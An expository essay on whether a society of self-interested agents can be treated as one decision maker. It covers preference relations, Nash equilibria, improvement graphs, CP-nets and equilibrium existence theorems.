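# Can a Society of Self-Interested Agents Be Treated as One Decision Maker? Equilibrium as a Preference over Joint States

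## What would it mean to treat a society as one decision maker?

Game theory studies situations in which several agents each make a choice and the result for each depends on the choices of all. The agents may be people, firms or states, each with its own aims. Decision theory deals with a single agent who picks from a set of alternatives. In everyday speech, people often mix the two by saying that an industry holds back its output or that a country prefers peace to war, as though the group were one agent with one ranking of outcomes. This is mostly shorthand, but in some cases a mathematician can make it exact by writing down a single ranking whose top states are the ones where the society settles. How much such a ranking would prove depends on what economists require of a single agent's ranking.

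### A single agent

Suppose an agent compares the states in a set X two at a time. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent regards x as at least as good as y, and x ≻ y means that x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not. The relation ≽ is complete if, for every pair of states x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) call a relation a "preference relation" only if it has both properties.

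Either property can fail, even for one person. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a parent who considers x at least as good as y only when all the children do. This relation is transitive, but if two children disagree about a pair, the parent has no ranking of it. Transitivity can fail when someone judges by three criteria and goes with the majority. If the criteria rank the alternatives a, b and c as abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. This relation is complete but not transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein also asked readers of a website to make 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. By April 2018, only 15% of some 1,300 responses contained no violations of transitivity. The single decision maker of theory is already an idealisation, and a society that falls short of it may be no worse than most of its members.

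A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each state so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Every preference relation on a finite set has one. We can build it by assigning 1 to the worst states, 2 to the worst of the remaining states, and so on until every state has a number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3u − 7 represents the same preferences as u.

When the set of states is infinite, a complete and transitive preference may have no utility function. Suppose the states are the points in a square with sides of length 1, and the agent cares first about the horizontal coordinate and uses the vertical one only to break ties. No utility function represents this preference. If one did, it would give the top point (x, 1) a higher number than the bottom point (x, 0) at every horizontal position x, and some fraction would lie between the two numbers. The gaps for different positions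 never overlap, so every position would need its own fraction, but Cantor proved that there are more positions than fractions. Continuity rules out such cases. It requires, roughly, that a tiny change in a state not overturn a strict preference. A complete, transitive and continuous relation has a utility function, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* (2015).

A state is maximal if the relation ranks no other state above it. Osborne and Rubinstein instead call a state maximal if it is at least as good as every other. The two definitions agree when the relation is complete, but they differ for the parent with two quarrelling children, where each child's favourite is maximal in the sense used here although neither is at least as good as the other. Every preference relation on a finite, non-empty set has at least one maximal state, a fact used below.

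### Games and equilibria

The simplest theory of a single agent is that it picks a best action according to its preference relation. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) models a game by extending this theory to many agents. Each agent i = 1, …, n has a set Sᵢ of available strategies. A joint state s = (s₁, …, sₙ) lists one strategy for every agent, and S is the set of all joint states. If agents cared only about their own choices, the game would be n unrelated decision problems, so each agent has a utility function uᵢ over all of S, which allows it to care about what the others do as well.

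Write (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the joint state that differs from s only in that agent i has switched to tᵢ. A joint state s is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every strategy tᵢ in Sᵢ.

At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, though it may be indifferent between staying and moving. Nash (1951) introduced this definition in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assuming that the agents form no coalitions and do not communicate. Two agents might therefore still gain by changing their choices together. The definition also does not describe how the agents would reach an equilibrium.

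With only one agent, this reduces to the case in the previous subsection. An equilibrium of a one-player game is a maximal state, meaning a strategy to which the player prefers no other. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (2025) derives equilibrium from a few axioms about choice, some of which become redundant in one-player games. The single decision maker is therefore a special case of a society. It is much less obvious whether a society of many agents is ever a case of the single decision maker.

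The numbers in a game are utilities, which need not equal money. In the traveler's dilemma, two people each name a whole number of dollars from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the higher one also gives $5 to the other. If the players care only about their own dollars, the only equilibrium is for both to name 180, because naming a dollar less than the other player earns more than matching any number above 180. Of about 21,000 students of game theory who answered the question online, 22% chose 180 and 43% chose 300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many of them had other preferences, such as a dislike of gaining a few dollars at someone else's expense. From here on, payoffs include everything an agent cares about.

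### Three small games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects who can each confess and implicate the other. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent who picks the row.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Defect | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 9 instead of 6 by defecting against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 by defecting against a defector. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so (defect, defect) is the only equilibrium, although both agents prefer (cooperate, cooperate).

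The coordination game has two agents who want to match, and who agree about which match is better.

| Coordination game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria. At (B, B), both agents can see that (A, A) would double their payoffs, but if only one switches to A, that agent's payoff drops to 0.

In matching pennies, each agent shows heads or tails. The row agent wins if the coins match and the column agent wins if they differ.

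| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell someone is losing and could win by turning a coin over. There is no equilibrium.

Nash proved that if agents may randomise (play "mixed strategies") and each maximises its expected payoff, every game with finitely many agents and strategies has an equilibrium. In matching pennies, both agents show heads half the time and have an expected payoff of 0. The coordination game gains a third equilibrium, in which each agent plays A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Both options then give an average payoff of 2/3, less than each agent would get if both settled on B. Unless randomising is mentioned, "equilibrium" will mean one without it.

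### Four claims under one phrase

For a single agent, choices, ranking and utility function go together. If the agent's choices are consistent enough, they reveal a preference relation, and on a finite set that relation has a utility function. The ranking also has a second use. In *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter published by Cambridge University Press, the ranking that governs what people choose is also the one that welfare economists try to help them climb. In a society these things can come apart, so someone who calls a society one decision maker may be claiming any of the following:

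1. The equilibria are the maximal states of one relation over joint states.
2. The equilibria are the peaks of one function over joint states.
3. When the available options change, the society's choices change as a single chooser's would.
4. The relation tracks the good of the members.

It is easy to find a relation with the equilibria at its top, because where a game has equilibria, one can declare each of them better than every state that isn't one. The claim becomes interesting when the relation comes from the agents' own utilities and moves. In *CP-nets and Nash equilibria*, Apt, Rossi and Venable found such a relation in a model of one person's tastes. A CP-net (conditional preference network) records preferences about one feature at a time with the other features held fixed, such as red wine over white if there is meat. An outcome is optimal if no change to a single feature improves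 it. Apt and colleagues turned each feature into an agent and proved that the optimal outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the resulting game. They also proved the converse by turning any game in which agents are never indifferent between their own strategies into a CP-net, so to this extent a society of agents has the same form as one person choosing feature by feature.

But the relation need not be a preference relation, which must be complete and transitive. Matching pennies has four joint states and no equilibrium, while every preference relation on four states has a maximal state. So no preference relation can have that game's equilibria as its maximal states. A cyclic relation can, and Apt and colleagues give an example of a person whose conditional tastes form such a cycle.

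A single function is a stronger requirement. A state is a peak if no agent can raise the function by changing only its own choice. Matching pennies fails the requirement because any function on four states has a highest value, and the state with that value would be a peak, yet in every state of the game one agent can gain by switching. The coordination game passes because the agents' shared payoff can serve as the function, with peaks of 2 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B). A single agent free to pick any of the four states would never stop at the lower peak, so agents who reach a peak have not necessarily maximised the function. Agents can also be in conflict and still share a function. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, lists the prisoner's dilemma and competition between firms over output among the games where incentives to deviate are as though the agents had a common payoff. This does not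 settle what the function measures, and Monderer and Shapley, who introduced these games, left open what the firms "jointly maximize".

*Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, gives the standard test for whether choices from changing sets of options fit a single complete and transitive relation. For finite sets, they fit exactly when they satisfy two properties. Property alpha says that a state chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. Property beta says that if two states are both chosen from a set, then any larger set containing the first has either both chosen or neither. Let a society's "choice" be the set of its equilibria, and let its options change as agents gain or lose strategies. Alpha then holds, because removing strategies that nobody is using cannot give any agent a new reason to switch.

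Beta can fail even when the agents have identical interests. In the coordination game, the row agent could have a third strategy that pays both agents 1.5 if the column agent plays B and 1.8 if the column agent plays A. The row agent would then leave (B, B) to get 1.5, but (A, A) would remain an equilibrium because 2 is still the highest payoff. One function, the shared payoff, describes both games perfectly, yet both states are chosen in the original game and only (A, A) is chosen in the larger one. A single chooser who was indifferent between the two states would not drop one and keep the other.

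The prisoner's dilemma has the opposite problem, because the society chooses consistently but its ranking has little to do with the good of its members. When one agent cannot defect, the other still does, and when neither can, both cooperate. These choices all fit a single ranking with (defect, defect) at the top, the two states with a lone defector in the middle and (cooperate, cooperate) at the bottom. Yet both members prefer the bottom state to the top one. A different relation would not help, since no relation can have (defect, defect) as a maximal state and also rank (cooperate, cooperate) above it.

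Some economists would object to treating a society as a decision maker at all. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, start from the premise that only individuals choose. They treat group decisions as the results of individual choices made under agreed rules, and see no reason to expect or want those results to be as orderly as a rational person's choices. This is a fair objection to assuming that a society chooses consistently as its options change, or that its ranking must serve some common good. It has much less force against the claims about maximal states and peaks, which give the group no goal and only combine the individuals' own incentives into one object.

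All four claims, as stated here, rest on the same assumptions:

- There is one set of joint states, common to all the agents, and a joint state contains everything their choices depend on. This is the shared-state assumption, and the one on which most depends.
- Each agent controls exactly one component of the joint state, its own strategy.
- Each agent's utility function stays fixed while the agents move.
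- The agents know which options they have.

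## Can the moves of separate agents be read as one preference relation?

An agent's utility function covers all joint states, but the agent can move between them only by changing its own strategy. The most direct way to build a ranking for the whole society is to combine all the comparisons that some agent could act on alone.

### From single moves to a ranking

Write down every joint state. Wherever two states differ in one agent's strategy alone, draw an arrow towards the state that gives that agent the higher utility. If the agent gets the same from both, draw nothing. In symbols, an arrow runs from s to t if, for some agent i,

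t = (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) and uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s).

Each arrow is a unilateral improvement. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys the uses of this kind of diagram, also called the better-response graph, game graph or state graph.

Arrows directly compare few pairs of states. Ten agents with two strategies each have 1,024 joint states, which make 523,776 pairs, and only 5,120 of those pairs differ in a single agent's choice. Chains of arrows compare many of the other pairs. The improvement relation ranks t above s if a chain of one or more arrows leads from s to t, no matter which agents make the moves. It is transitive because a chain from s to t followed by a chain from t to r is a chain from s to r.

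The maximal states of this relation are exactly the equilibria. A state with an outgoing arrow is not maximal, because the state at the other end ranks above it. If a state has no outgoing arrow, no chain can start there, so nothing ranks above it. In such a state, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The result holds even in a game without equilibria, such as matching pennies, where the arrows run in a circle, so every state ranks above itself and none is maximal.

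The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition. The relation's ranking of the states below the top is more informative, and more questionable.

Biggar and Shames mark a tie with a pair of arrows, one in each direction, as do Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*. Under that convention, a state without outgoing arrows is a strict equilibrium, where every agent would lose by switching. If arrows are drawn only for gains, the states without outgoing arrows also include equilibria in which some agent is indifferent.

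Any switch that benefits the agent making it gets an arrow, even if that agent had a better switch. Keeping only the best switches would leave the equilibria unchanged but could remove chains. Biggar and Shames give a two-player game in which improving switches lead from every state to the only equilibrium, but players who make only their best switches can get stuck in a cycle of four states.

A chain can describe a process in which agents take turns improving their positions. *Paradoxes in Social Networks with Multiple Products* (2013) uses the term "improvement path" for a chain that continues as long as anyone can gain, and a finite improvement path ends in an equilibrium. But the relation requires only that a chain exist, so it stays the same even if agents actually move at the same time or fail to notice an improvement.

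### One person's tastes, one feature at a time

The same construction exists in the study of individual preferences. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife, while they were choosing a table, that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one if the two are alike in height, wood, price and so on. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (*CP-nets*, 2011) developed the CP-nets of the previous section to express such "all else equal" preferences, so that software could advise people without the patience to rank every possible product.

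One of their examples is a dinner of soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Starting from vegetable soup with white wine, the diner would improve the meal at each step by changing the wine to red, then the soup to fish, then the wine back to white. These steps cover all four possible meals, so three statements about single features produce a complete ranking. The ranking also puts fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine, which gives the choice of soup priority over the match between soup and wine, though the diner never stated that priority.

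Adding a main course leaves one pair of dinners unranked. The diner now prefers meat to fish as the main course, and wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. The eight possible dinners form 28 pairs, and in every pair but one, a chain leads from one dinner to the other. One dinner in the unranked pair is fish with vegetable soup and red wine, where only the main course is wrong. The other is meat with vegetable soup and white wine, where the main course is right but the soup and the wine are both wrong.

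Boutilier and colleagues proved that if the dependencies between features form no loops, a chain leads from one outcome to another exactly when every complete ranking that fits the diner's statements puts the second outcome higher. If there is no chain, the statements do not determine which outcome ranks higher, but the diner may still have a preference, and another question might reveal it.

A game already specifies every agent's utility at every joint state, so a gap in its improvement relation does not come from missing information about the agents' preferences. Adding up utilities or taking a vote could fill the gap, but either would introduce a new rule for combining the agents' interests.

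### Features as players

Apt and colleagues turn a CP-net into a game by making each feature a player and the feature's possible values that player's strategies. For example, the player for wine prefers "white" when the player for soup has chosen "fish". An improving change to one feature is then a unilateral improvement by one player, so the CP-net's optimal outcomes match the game's equilibria.

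Translating a game into a CP-net turns each player into a feature whose best value may depend on all the other features. Apt and colleagues show that removing any dependencies that make no difference leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Since the two constructions have the same arrows, they also have the same chains, so the correspondence covers the whole ranking and not only the states at the top.

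The players in these games have no utility numbers. Each player only ranks its own strategies for every combination of the others' choices, and the improvement relation uses only these rankings. Apt and colleagues require the rankings to be strict, with no ties. Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007) note in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints* that allowing ties would require changing the definition of an optimal outcome.

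An example from Boutilier and colleagues, recast here as a game, shows how ties can lead to a contradiction. The row agent is indifferent between A and B, and the column agent wants to match it. Suppose that a tie for the agent who switches counts as a tie for the society. Then (A, A) is better than (A, B) because the column agent prefers to match, and (A, B) is as good as (B, B) because the row agent is indifferent. In the same way, (B, B) is better than (B, A), which is as good as (A, A). So (A, A) is better than itself. The mistake is to treat the row agent's indifference as the society's when the column agent is not indifferent. If only strict gains for the agent who switches count as preferences of the society, the contradiction disappears and the two matching states are both equilibria.

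When the dependencies form a hierarchy, the ranking comes close to that of a single decision maker. Suppose each agent's preferred strategy depends only on the choices of agents above it, and there are no ties. The agent at the top has one best choice, the next has one best reply to it, and so on down. The society therefore has exactly one equilibrium, and chains lead to it from every other state. Boutilier and colleagues use this top-down procedure to find a person's best outcome without comparing every outcome.

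Without a hierarchy, even comparing two outcomes in the ranking can be difficult. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that deciding whether one outcome ranks above another in a general CP-net is PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe that no fast method solves them all. The difficulty arises when a short list of conditional preferences describes an enormous number of outcomes. In a game small enough to write out in full, one can compare outcomes by following the arrows.

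### The ranking in the prisoner's dilemma

Four arrows connect the four states of the prisoner's dilemma:

- From (cooperate, cooperate), one arrow leads to each state with a lone defector, because the agent who switches goes from 6 to 9.
- From each state with a lone defector, one arrow leads to (defect, defect), because the remaining cooperator goes from 0 to 1.

Chains of these arrows give the same ranking that fitted the society's choices in the previous section, except that the two outcomes where only one member defects are now unranked against each other. (Defect, defect) still ranks above (cooperate, cooperate), even though both members prefer (cooperate, cooperate).

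The reversal comes from joining the arrows. If the row agent defects first, its payoff rises from 6 to 9 and the column agent's falls from 6 to 0. When the column agent then defects, its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the row agent's falls from 9 to 1. Each agent gains from its own move but loses more from the other's, so both end up 5 worse off. The first arrow represents the row agent's preference and the second represents the column agent's, so joining them produces a chain whose end neither agent prefers to its beginning.

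Apt and colleagues also write the prisoner's dilemma as a CP-net, with the same arrows. If the CP-net describes one person's tastes, the conclusion is unobjectionable. Someone who thinks that each of two changes improves an outcome, whatever the other feature is, ought to prefer the outcome with both changes, because the same person judges both steps and considers the whole outcome each time. In the game, a different agent judges each step and counts only its own utility.

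The main weakness in reading the improvement relation as a preference is that it is transitive only because its definition counts chains of steps. Someone who prefers b to a and c to b has reason to prefer c to a, but that reason is absent when the two preferences belong to different people. The relation describes which states a society can reach through individually profitable steps, but no one in the society need prefer the last state to the first.

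### Unranked is not the same as equally good

In the coordination game, arrows lead from each mismatched state to both matched states, since either agent can produce a match by switching. No arrow leads out of (A, A) or (B, B), so both are maximal. Since no chain can start at either one, neither ranks above the other.

By the same reasoning, the improvement relation cannot rank any two equilibria of a game against each other, so it is incomplete in every game with several equilibria. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner with this pattern of preferences, who prefers red wine if the meal is meat and white if it is fish, and prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. No other meal beats either of the two matching meals, and the diner's stated preferences do not rank the two.

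Goldsmith and colleagues call two different outcomes "dominance-equivalent" if chains lead both ways between them, and "dominance-incomparable" if no chain leads either way. The equilibria (A, A) and (B, B) are dominance-incomparable, so this relation does not rank them as equally good.

Raising each agent's payoff at (B, B) from 1 to 1.1 leaves all the arrows unchanged, so (A, A) and (B, B) remain unranked. If the society had been indifferent between the two equilibria, even this small improvement should have made it prefer (B, B). Raising the payoff to 3, so that both agents now prefer (B, B) to (A, A), does not rank them either.

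This compares two different games, but the argument also works within one game if the row agent has a third strategy, B⁺, that is slightly better than B when the column agent plays B.

| Coordination with a small improvement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B⁺ | 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Treating every unranked pair of states as a tie would break transitivity. An arrow leads from (B, B) to (B⁺, B), so (B⁺, B) ranks above (B, B), while (A, A) is unranked against both. If (A, A) tied with (B, B), transitivity would require (B⁺, B) to rank above (A, A), but those two states would also be tied.

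Philosophers use the same form of reasoning, called the small improvement argument, to claim that some valuable things are incomparable. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that this reasoning may mistake vagueness in phrases such as "better than" for incomparability. The objection is serious when comparing, say, the value of two careers, but it does not apply to the improvement relation, because a chain of arrows either exists or does not.

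Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may also be able to tell an indifferent individual from an indecisive one by what the person chooses. This contradicts the common view among economists that choices can reveal only complete preferences.

In two-player games, all such gaps between equilibria come from one pattern. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) defines a sink component as a group of states in which chains connect every state to every other and no arrow leads out. Without ties, each equilibrium is a sink component of one state. The paper proves that a two-player game can have more than one sink component only if it contains the coordination game's pattern of arrows between two strategies of one player and two of the other. So a two-player game without ties that has several equilibria contains a coordination problem.

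### What the arrows leave out

An arrow shows which agent can gain by switching, but not how much. If agents do not randomise, the size of the gain does not affect which states are equilibria. It does affect the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, where each agent plays A with probability 1/3. Raising the payoff at (B, B) to 1.1 raises that probability to about 0.35, although no arrow changes. Biggar and Shames describe a weighted version of the diagram that labels each arrow with the size of the gain.

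Sizes can also matter for where agents end up over time, because payoffs that produce the same arrows can lead to very different long-run behaviour. Abbadi and colleagues study agents who play a game repeatedly, keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and shift gradually towards strategies with higher totals. In some cases the arrows are enough to predict the result. For example, agents who start close to a strict equilibrium will approach it whatever the exact payoffs. But Abbadi and colleagues also construct a three-player game with a group of states that no arrow leaves, where play can start very close to the group and still drift away.

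The arrows also leave out how a move affects the agents who do not move. This omission is more serious because weighting the arrows does not fix it. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets a bonus of 10 whenever the other agent defects.

| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 10, 9 |
| Defect | 9, 10 | 11, 11 |

An agent's own choice doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus, so switching actions changes its payoff by the same amount as before. Defecting still adds 3 to an agent's payoff if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The two games therefore have the same arrows, the same weights and the same ranking of states. But (defect, defect) is now the best state for both agents, while in the original game both preferred (cooperate, cooperate) to it.

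Biggar and Shames explain that a similar bonus can give any chosen state of any game the highest total utility without changing the game's equilibria. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes that games differing only by such a bonus have the same better responses and equilibria, but the payoffs at those equilibria may differ. So one cannot tell from the improvement relation alone whether a society's top state is good or bad for its members.

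Finally, no arrow stands for a joint move by several agents, so no chain leads from (B, B) to (A, A) in the coordination game, although both agents would gain from the change.

One could add arrows for joint moves that benefit every agent who moves. This would work well in the coordination game, where (A, A) would then rank above (B, B) and become the only maximal state. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would add an arrow from (defect, defect) to (cooperate, cooperate), because both agents' payoffs would rise from 1 to 6. But the existing arrows lead from (cooperate, cooperate) through a one-sided defection back to (defect, defect), so every state would lie on a cycle and none would be maximal. Also requiring the consent of agents who do not move would avoid these cycles, but the maximal states would no longer be the equilibria.

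## How do existence proofs turn many agents into one?

In a small game, one can look for an equilibrium by checking every joint state. This is impossible when agents choose from a continuum, such as all prices between $0 and $10, and an equilibrium may not exist. Even a lone agent who wants the largest number below 1 has no best choice, since a larger one always exists. Economists therefore looked for general conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. One method was to combine all the agents into a single relation and prove that this relation has a maximal state.

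As Yannelis (1985) recounts in *On Cores of Weakly Balanced Games Without Ordered Preferences*, Arrow and Debreu proved that a market economy has an equilibrium by converting it into a game and applying Debreu's existence theorem for games. Later economists extended such theorems to agents whose preferences are neither complete nor transitive, partly because experiments had found people who seemed to choose intransitively. The society's relation doesn't need to be complete or transitive for these proofs either.

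### A top without transitivity

Say that x beats y if the relation ranks x above y. In matching pennies, the improvement relation runs in a circle and leaves no state unbeaten. Yannelis and Prabhakar (1983), in *Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in Linear Topological Spaces*, gave conditions under which an unbeaten state must exist, whether or not the relation has cycles:

- The set of states is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and compact, which for ordinary lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own edges.
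- No state is a weighted average of states that beat it.
- If x beats y, then x also beats every state close enough to y.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that every state is beaten by another. By the third condition, each winning state beats a whole region, and these regions together cover the set. Because the set is compact, finitely many winning states beat regions that cover it. The proof then defines f(y), for each state y, as a weighted average of the states on this finite list that beat y, with weights that vary continuously with y. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from such a set to itself leaves some point unmoved, so f(y) = y for some y. That y is a weighted average of states that beat it, which contradicts the second condition.

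### Adding up separate switches

To use this result, we need a relation whose unbeaten states are the equilibria. Nikaido and Isoda built one in 1955 from the function

U(x, y) = u₁(x₁, y₋₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ, y₋ₙ).

To compare joint states x and y, each agent considers switching from its part of y to its part of x while everyone else stays at y. U(x, y) is the sum of the payoffs the agents would get from these separate switches, and U(y, y) is their total payoff at y. The composite relation ranks x above y when U(x, y) > U(y, y).

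Suppose y is an equilibrium. Then uᵢ(xᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(y) for every agent i and every state x. Adding these inequalities gives U(x, y) ≤ U(y, y), so no state is preferred to y.

Now suppose y is not an equilibrium. Then some agent i can gain by switching to a strategy xᵢ. Let x be the state that results when only i switches. The other agents contribute the same amounts to U(x, y) and U(y, y), so the difference is agent i's gain, and x beats y. The unbeaten states are therefore exactly the equilibria.

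Baye, Tian and Zhou (1990) extended this result to infinitely many agents in *The Existence of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*. They also noted that the first half of the proof requires every combination of strategies to be possible. Suppose two agents claim shares of a cake, and their claims cannot total more than the whole cake. The first agent's payoff is twice its share, and the second's is its share. If the second agent has the whole cake, neither can gain by changing only its own claim, so this is an equilibrium. But the state in which the first agent has the whole cake beats it by 2 to 1, because U counts the first agent's switch as though both could have the whole cake at once.

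Matching pennies shows how a cyclic relation can still have a top, a state that no other state beats. Suppose the agents randomise, and let a be the row agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and b the same difference for the column agent. The expected payoffs are ab for the row agent and −ab for the column agent. A state (a, b) then beats a state (c, d) exactly when ad > bc. If we draw the states as a square centred on (0, 0), each state other than the centre loses to those less than half a turn clockwise from it. The relation therefore cycles around the square, but no state beats the centre, where both agents show heads half the time.

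Unlike a utility function, which gives x one number, U gives x a different number for each y that it challenges. Reny's (2020) survey, *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, turns this construction into a game that reduces the society to two players, a challenger who chooses x and an incumbent who chooses y. Their payoffs are U(x, y) and U(y, x), respectively. If both players choosing y is an equilibrium of this game, then y is an equilibrium of the original game.

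### Combining better replies without utilities

The sum also depends on how we scale each agent's utility. In matching pennies without randomising, when we compare (tails, tails) with (heads, heads), the row agent loses 2 and the column agent gains 2, so neither state beats the other. If we double the column agent's payoffs, its gain becomes 4 and each state beats the other. Doubling the payoffs changes the composite relation even though it leaves every agent's preferences the same. It does not change which states are unbeaten.

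A construction that uses only the agents' preferences avoids this problem. *The reduction of qualitative games* (2013) defines a "qualitative game" by listing each agent's better replies at every joint state, without utilities. An agent is an objector at a joint state y if it has a better reply to y. A joint state x beats y if y has at least one objector and every objector's part of x is a better reply to y. The other agents' parts of x can be anything.

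Again, the unbeaten states are the equilibria. If y has no objectors, no state beats it. If it has objectors, y loses to the state in which each objector switches to a better reply and everyone else keeps their current choice.

Yannelis combined preferences in a similar way to study the core, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members. At each state outside the core, some group objects, and the composite relation keeps only the alternatives that everyone in that group prefers. Borglin and Keiding's *Existence of equilibrium actions and of equilibrium* (1976) had earlier proved an existence theorem for games with finitely many agents. Yannelis and Prabhakar explain that this proof fails for infinitely many agents because it relies on the fact that the overlap of finitely many open sets is open. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it that is also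 in the set. The overlap of infinitely many open sets may not be open. For example, the intervals from −1 to 1, −1/2 to 1/2, −1/3 to 1/3 and so on share only the point 0, which leaves no room around it.

Yannelis and Prabhakar's own proof assigns each objector one strategy, which is a better reply or an average of better replies and changes continuously with the state. Agents who do not object may use any strategy available to them. A fixed-point theorem then gives a state y in which everyone's strategy fits these rules. An objector at y would already be playing an average of its better replies. Yannelis and Prabhakar assume that this never happens, so no agent objects at y.

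Because each agent's strategy set is convex, any average of its strategies is also available to it. An agent's current strategy must also never be an average of its better replies. This rules out, for example, a firm that charges $5 and would earn more at either $4 or $6. Continuity requires that a better reply to one state remain a better reply to nearby states, so the assigned strategies can change without jumps.

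### Which conditions are necessary?

Many games have equilibria without meeting these conditions. In an example from Baye and colleagues, two agents each pick a number from 0 to 1. Each receives its own number, minus a penalty if that number is higher than the other agent's. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and the other agent picks 0.4. An agent then gets 0.4 by matching it, 0.2 by picking 0.5 and 0.7 by picking 1. The payoff rises, drops and rises again as the agent's number increases, so the standard theorems do not apply, but both agents picking 1 is still an equilibrium.

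Baye, Tian and Zhou (1993), in *Characterizations of the Existence of Equilibria in Games with Discontinuous and Non-quasiconcave Payoffs*, replaced the usual assumptions about each agent's payoffs with two conditions on the sum U:

- **Diagonal transfer continuity.** If y is not an equilibrium, some single state beats y and every state near it. This state need not be the one that first showed y to be beatable.
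- **Diagonal transfer quasiconcavity.** For any finite list of challengers, one can find a matching list of candidates, one for each challenger, with the following property. Take any of the candidates and form any weighted average of them. At least one of the matching challengers fails to beat that average.

If the set of states is compact and convex, the two conditions together guarantee an equilibrium. Any game with an equilibrium satisfies the second condition, but it may not satisfy the first. The second holds because we can use an equilibrium e as the candidate for every challenger. Every average of the candidates is then e, which no challenger beats.

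A one-agent game shows why the first condition is not necessary. Suppose the agent picks a number from 0 to 1 and gets a payoff of 1 if the number is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Every number above 1/2 is a best choice, so there are best choices arbitrarily close to 1/2, but 1/2 is not one of them.

If a game fails a necessary condition for equilibrium, it has no equilibrium. Baye and colleagues apply their condition to Hotelling's model of competing sellers and conclude that it lacks an equilibrium because the second condition fails. Others had attributed this to the shape of the individual payoffs. The condition is less helpful for finding equilibria. In the 1990 paper, Baye and colleagues check an earlier version of it in three games, and each time they use a known equilibrium as every candidate. Reny writes in his survey that the condition is hard to check in practice and can fail even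 when each agent's payoff has the usual single-peaked shape in its own strategy.

Nessah and Tian (2008), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, report a condition found by Tian, based on chains of comparisons, that is necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium to exist in any kind of game. Tian (2010), in *On the Existence of Price Equilibrium in Economies with Excess Demand Functions*, develops the same idea for markets. Excess demand is the amount by which demand exceeds supply, and prices p "upset" prices q if the excess demand at q would have a positive total cost at p. The condition is that, for every q that is not an equilibrium, there are some prices r such that any prices that upset r, directly or through a chain, also upset all prices near q.

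If an equilibrium exists, the condition holds automatically, because we can choose the equilibrium as r and nothing upsets it. But Tian argues that the condition does not merely restate that an equilibrium exists, and gives an example where it holds without one. In a market with two goods and no zero prices, p upsets q whenever the first good costs more at p. There is always a higher price, so no equilibrium exists. The condition guarantees an equilibrium only with further assumptions, such as that excess demand is also defined at zero prices.

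### Conditions that use only preferences

Rescaling utilities does not change which states are equilibria, so Reny (2013), in an earlier paper also called *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, argued that an existence theorem should not depend on the scale. *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 1999) had required that near any state that is not an equilibrium, some agent be able to get strictly more than its limiting payoff, even if the others changed their strategies slightly. A change of scale can make this condition fail.

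Reny's replacement, "point security", is defined using only preferences. It requires that for every state y that is not an equilibrium, there is a region around y and a single list of strategies, one for each agent, that meet the following condition. For each state z in the region, at least one agent does better than at z by using its listed strategy, whatever the others do within the region. Point security guarantees an equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex, and each agent's preferences are complete, transitive and convex in its own strategy.

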